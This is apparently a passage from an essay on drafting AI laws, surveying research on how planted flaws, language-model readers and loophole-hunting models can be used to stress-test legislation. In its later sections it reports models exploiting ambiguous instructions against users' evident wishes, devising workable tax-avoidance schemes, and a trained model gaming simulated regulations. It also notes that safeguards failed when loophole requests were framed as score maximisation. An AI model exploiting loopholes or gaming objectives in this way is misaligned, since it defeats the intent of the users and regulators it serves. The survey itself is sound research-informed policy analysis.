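Ordinary readers look for the most natural meaning, so the drafter also needs people to look for loopholes. They could play a developer that wants to sell its model without publishing anything, and get credit for every argument that a competent lawyer would sign. The drafter then gives their successful arguments to the readers as new cases.

It's hard to know how much such a team has missed. In *Legal Zero-Days*, Sadler and Sherburn (2025) used a method that would help. They had lawyers plant serious flaws in real legislation, spending three to ten hours on each, and then asked language models to find them. In one case, the lawyers slightly changed some definitions in a technical law. The new definitions still matched the plain meaning of the words, but the law no longer prohibited conduct that people would expect to be illegal.

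A drafter could plant ten flaws in a copy of the bill before giving it to the team. If the team finds four of these and six genuine flaws, it is finding about 40% of the flaws, so the bill may have around 15 genuine ones, nine of them undiscovered. This assumes that the planted flaws are about as hard to find as the genuine ones, which is uncertain, but even a rough estimate is better than assuming the team found everything.

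The regulator should then publish the hard cases with the rule, giving the intended answer and the reason for each. Developers would then know how the rule applies to previews or students before planning a launch, and courts would have evidence of what the drafters meant.

Legislators may resist this, because vague wording can let people who disagree vote for the same text. Dong and colleagues studied four online consultations in Taiwan and Austria and found no reliable sign that more ambiguous statements won support from both opposing groups. In a separate British experiment, people were less likely to agree strongly with ambiguous statements, while opposition hardly changed. But the participants were members of the public rating statements, not legislators negotiating a bill, so vagueness may still help legislators reach a deal.

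### Using language models as readers

A drafter may want to test dozens of versions of a definition, but human readers are slow and expensive. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) used language models instead. The researchers asked five open-weight models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic wrote to guide its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

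That result probably makes the rules look less clear than they were. If five readers each make a random mistake 13% of the time, they will fail to agree unanimously about half the time even when the rule is perfectly clear. But for a rule requiring responses to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the models failed to agree in over 85% of conversations, which is hard to explain by random mistakes alone.

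He and colleagues then had a small model rewrite five of the rules. To judge the new versions, they gave another model 12 approaches to interpretation, such as reading a rule narrowly or according to its purpose, and measured how much its answers varied. In one method, the small model proposed ten versions in each round and kept the one that produced the least disagreement. Modest changes in wording greatly reduced disagreement on thousands of conversations they hadn't used for the rewriting.

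Some of the agreement came from changing the rule. One rule originally required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, and the new version only prohibits promoting or condoning them. Disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027 on the paper's scale. Most of the seven people who checked the new wording didn't think the meaning had changed substantially, but a lawyer might disagree. A similar change to a safety law could turn a duty to report incidents into a duty not to conceal them, which is easier to apply but requires much less.

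Models can also imitate a varied group of readers. Dong and colleagues had GPT-5 invent people with opposing interests, then had a smaller model answer as each of them. The resulting ranking of the 20 speech policies had a correlation of 0.48 with the human ranking, which is useful but far from a replacement for people. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much worse. On a set of policies designed to sound clear but divide readers, or to sound vague but produce agreement, the direct ratings put the policies in almost exactly the reverse order.

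Their method of writing cases may be more useful to a drafter than the simulated readers. GPT-5 read two policies at a time and tried to write cases that complied with one and violated the other. Doing this with two drafts of the same clause would show how a change in wording alters what the clause allows.

A single answer from a model is weak evidence of what a clause means. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that models' judgements of ordinary meaning changed with the phrasing of the question and often correlated poorly with people's judgements. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) cites earlier research in which some models gave inconsistent answers to the same legal question in up to half of queries, even on the setting meant to minimise randomness. A drafter who asks only once would miss this variation and might think a disputed word is clear.

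Models also have trouble with exceptions, which tend to multiply as a clause is redrafted. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested frontier models on real legislation. They correctly answered all 43 straightforward eligibility questions, but their accuracy fell sharply when the rules had exceptions to exceptions, and asking several times didn't help. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) proposes instead translating the rule into computer code and running scenarios through it. The code handles exceptions reliably, but whoever writes it must first decide what a word like "release" means.

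### Using language models to find loopholes

*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested whether models would exploit unclear instructions. In one experiment, a model had to keep as many objects as possible while complying with a user who asked for "some" of them. Llama 3.1 70B handed over only one object in 318 of 480 trials, although in a separate test it always identified that the user wanted more than one.

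Another experiment used tax rules of the form "A and B or C", which can mean either "(A and B) or C" or "A and (B or C)". Some models tended to choose the reading that meant less tax, but even the best fell far short of doing so every time. The same ambiguity could easily appear in an AI law. A duty to report on any model that "exceeds 10^26 operations and is available to the public or is in internal use" might cover every model in internal use, however small.

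Real tax law is a much harder test. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) reconstructed 36 known American tax schemes for a dataset called Shelter Check. Each scheme took an expert at least nine hours. They gave two models the relevant law, a taxpayer's situation and the taxpayer's goals, and asked for a scheme. An expert judged that 11 of the 36 schemes from OpenAI's o1-preview and seven from Claude 3.5 would work as written. One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. It uses a shared trust fund to give the taxpayer most of the loss from a pair of opposite bets and little of the matching gain.

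Liu, Mou and colleagues ran the largest of these tests on real rules in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026). They collected 32 sets of real regulations and contract terms with loopholes that were later closed, removed the corrections, and built a simplified simulation of each. They then trained a fairly small open model, Qwen3-30B, to get the best outcome it could within the rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. Whenever the model found one, the simulation added a rule against it.

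The model rediscovered 61% of the historical loopholes, and 91% of its strategies matched a known one. In a simulation of airline ticket rules, a single plan exploited nine of the ten recorded loopholes, including "hidden city" ticketing, in which a passenger books a cheaper flight to somewhere further away and gets off at the stopover. Without extra training, the same model found 54% when Liu and colleagues gave it the same number of attempts. A drafting office could therefore get much of the benefit by asking an ordinary model many times.

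These figures are somewhat uncertain. The loopholes were already public, so the model may have read about some of them before the experiment. Another model judged whether each strategy matched a historical loophole. Two people independently checked 100 of these comparisons and agreed with each other on only 83, although the judging model agreed with the final human verdict on 93.

The new rules often changed the wording without removing the underlying problem. In the drug patent and credit card simulations, the model adapted the same basic trick to each correction. The same could happen to the worked clause if a drafter only added the word "preview", since a developer could call its next launch a "research trial". If the duty instead depends on outsiders' access, renaming the launch doesn't avoid it.

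### False alarms and hostile users

A model may propose a reading that no court would accept. Blair-Stanek and colleagues deliberately broke each of their 36 schemes and asked three reasoning models whether the results were at least "viable", meaning that a taxpayer could reasonably argue for them. The models wrongly approved between 12 and 20 of the broken schemes. None called a broken scheme "correct", but this is partly because the researchers had kept revising the schemes until none did.

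A drafter should ask both questions about every proposed way around the definition, since an argument that would eventually lose in court can still delay enforcement. But experts have to check the answers, because adding an exception for every far-fetched argument would make the clause harder for everyone to read.

A model is also a poor judge of its own ideas. When Liu and colleagues asked theirs to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% as exploitative. Models can also miss serious flaws. The best of the six that Sadler and Sherburn tested found only 10% of the planted ones. Those models date from the first half of 2025, and current ones would probably do much better, but a bill may still have loopholes even if a model finds none.

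Companies that want to avoid a rule can use the same tools. GDELT Project's *Legislative Experiments With Gemini* describes using a Google research tool to look for loopholes in a pending US Senate bill on Russian sanctions, and a company's lawyers could do the same with any published draft. Safeguards may not stop them, because models in Liu and colleagues' tests often refused direct requests for loopholes but rarely refused when the task was to maximise a score. Blair-Stanek and colleagues publicly released only five of their 36 schemes but shared all of them with researchers at the US tax authority.

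Yulan He, one of Liu's co-authors, told *Science* that governments could use the approach to audit regulations before making them, according to ThePrint. But a law's wording may stay the same for years after it takes effect, while models improve. *Can we rely on law* is optimistic that legal tools can keep up with AI that finds loopholes, if institutions adapt in time. A regulator could at least repeat the tests whenever a much stronger model appears, and California's yearly review of its definitions would be a natural time to do so.

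Deciding whether to publish the hard cases is also more difficult if the tests reveal a gap that only the legislature can close. Keeping that case confidential until the legislature acts would avoid drawing attention to the gap, but companies with good models may find it anyway, and honest developers would be the last to learn of it.
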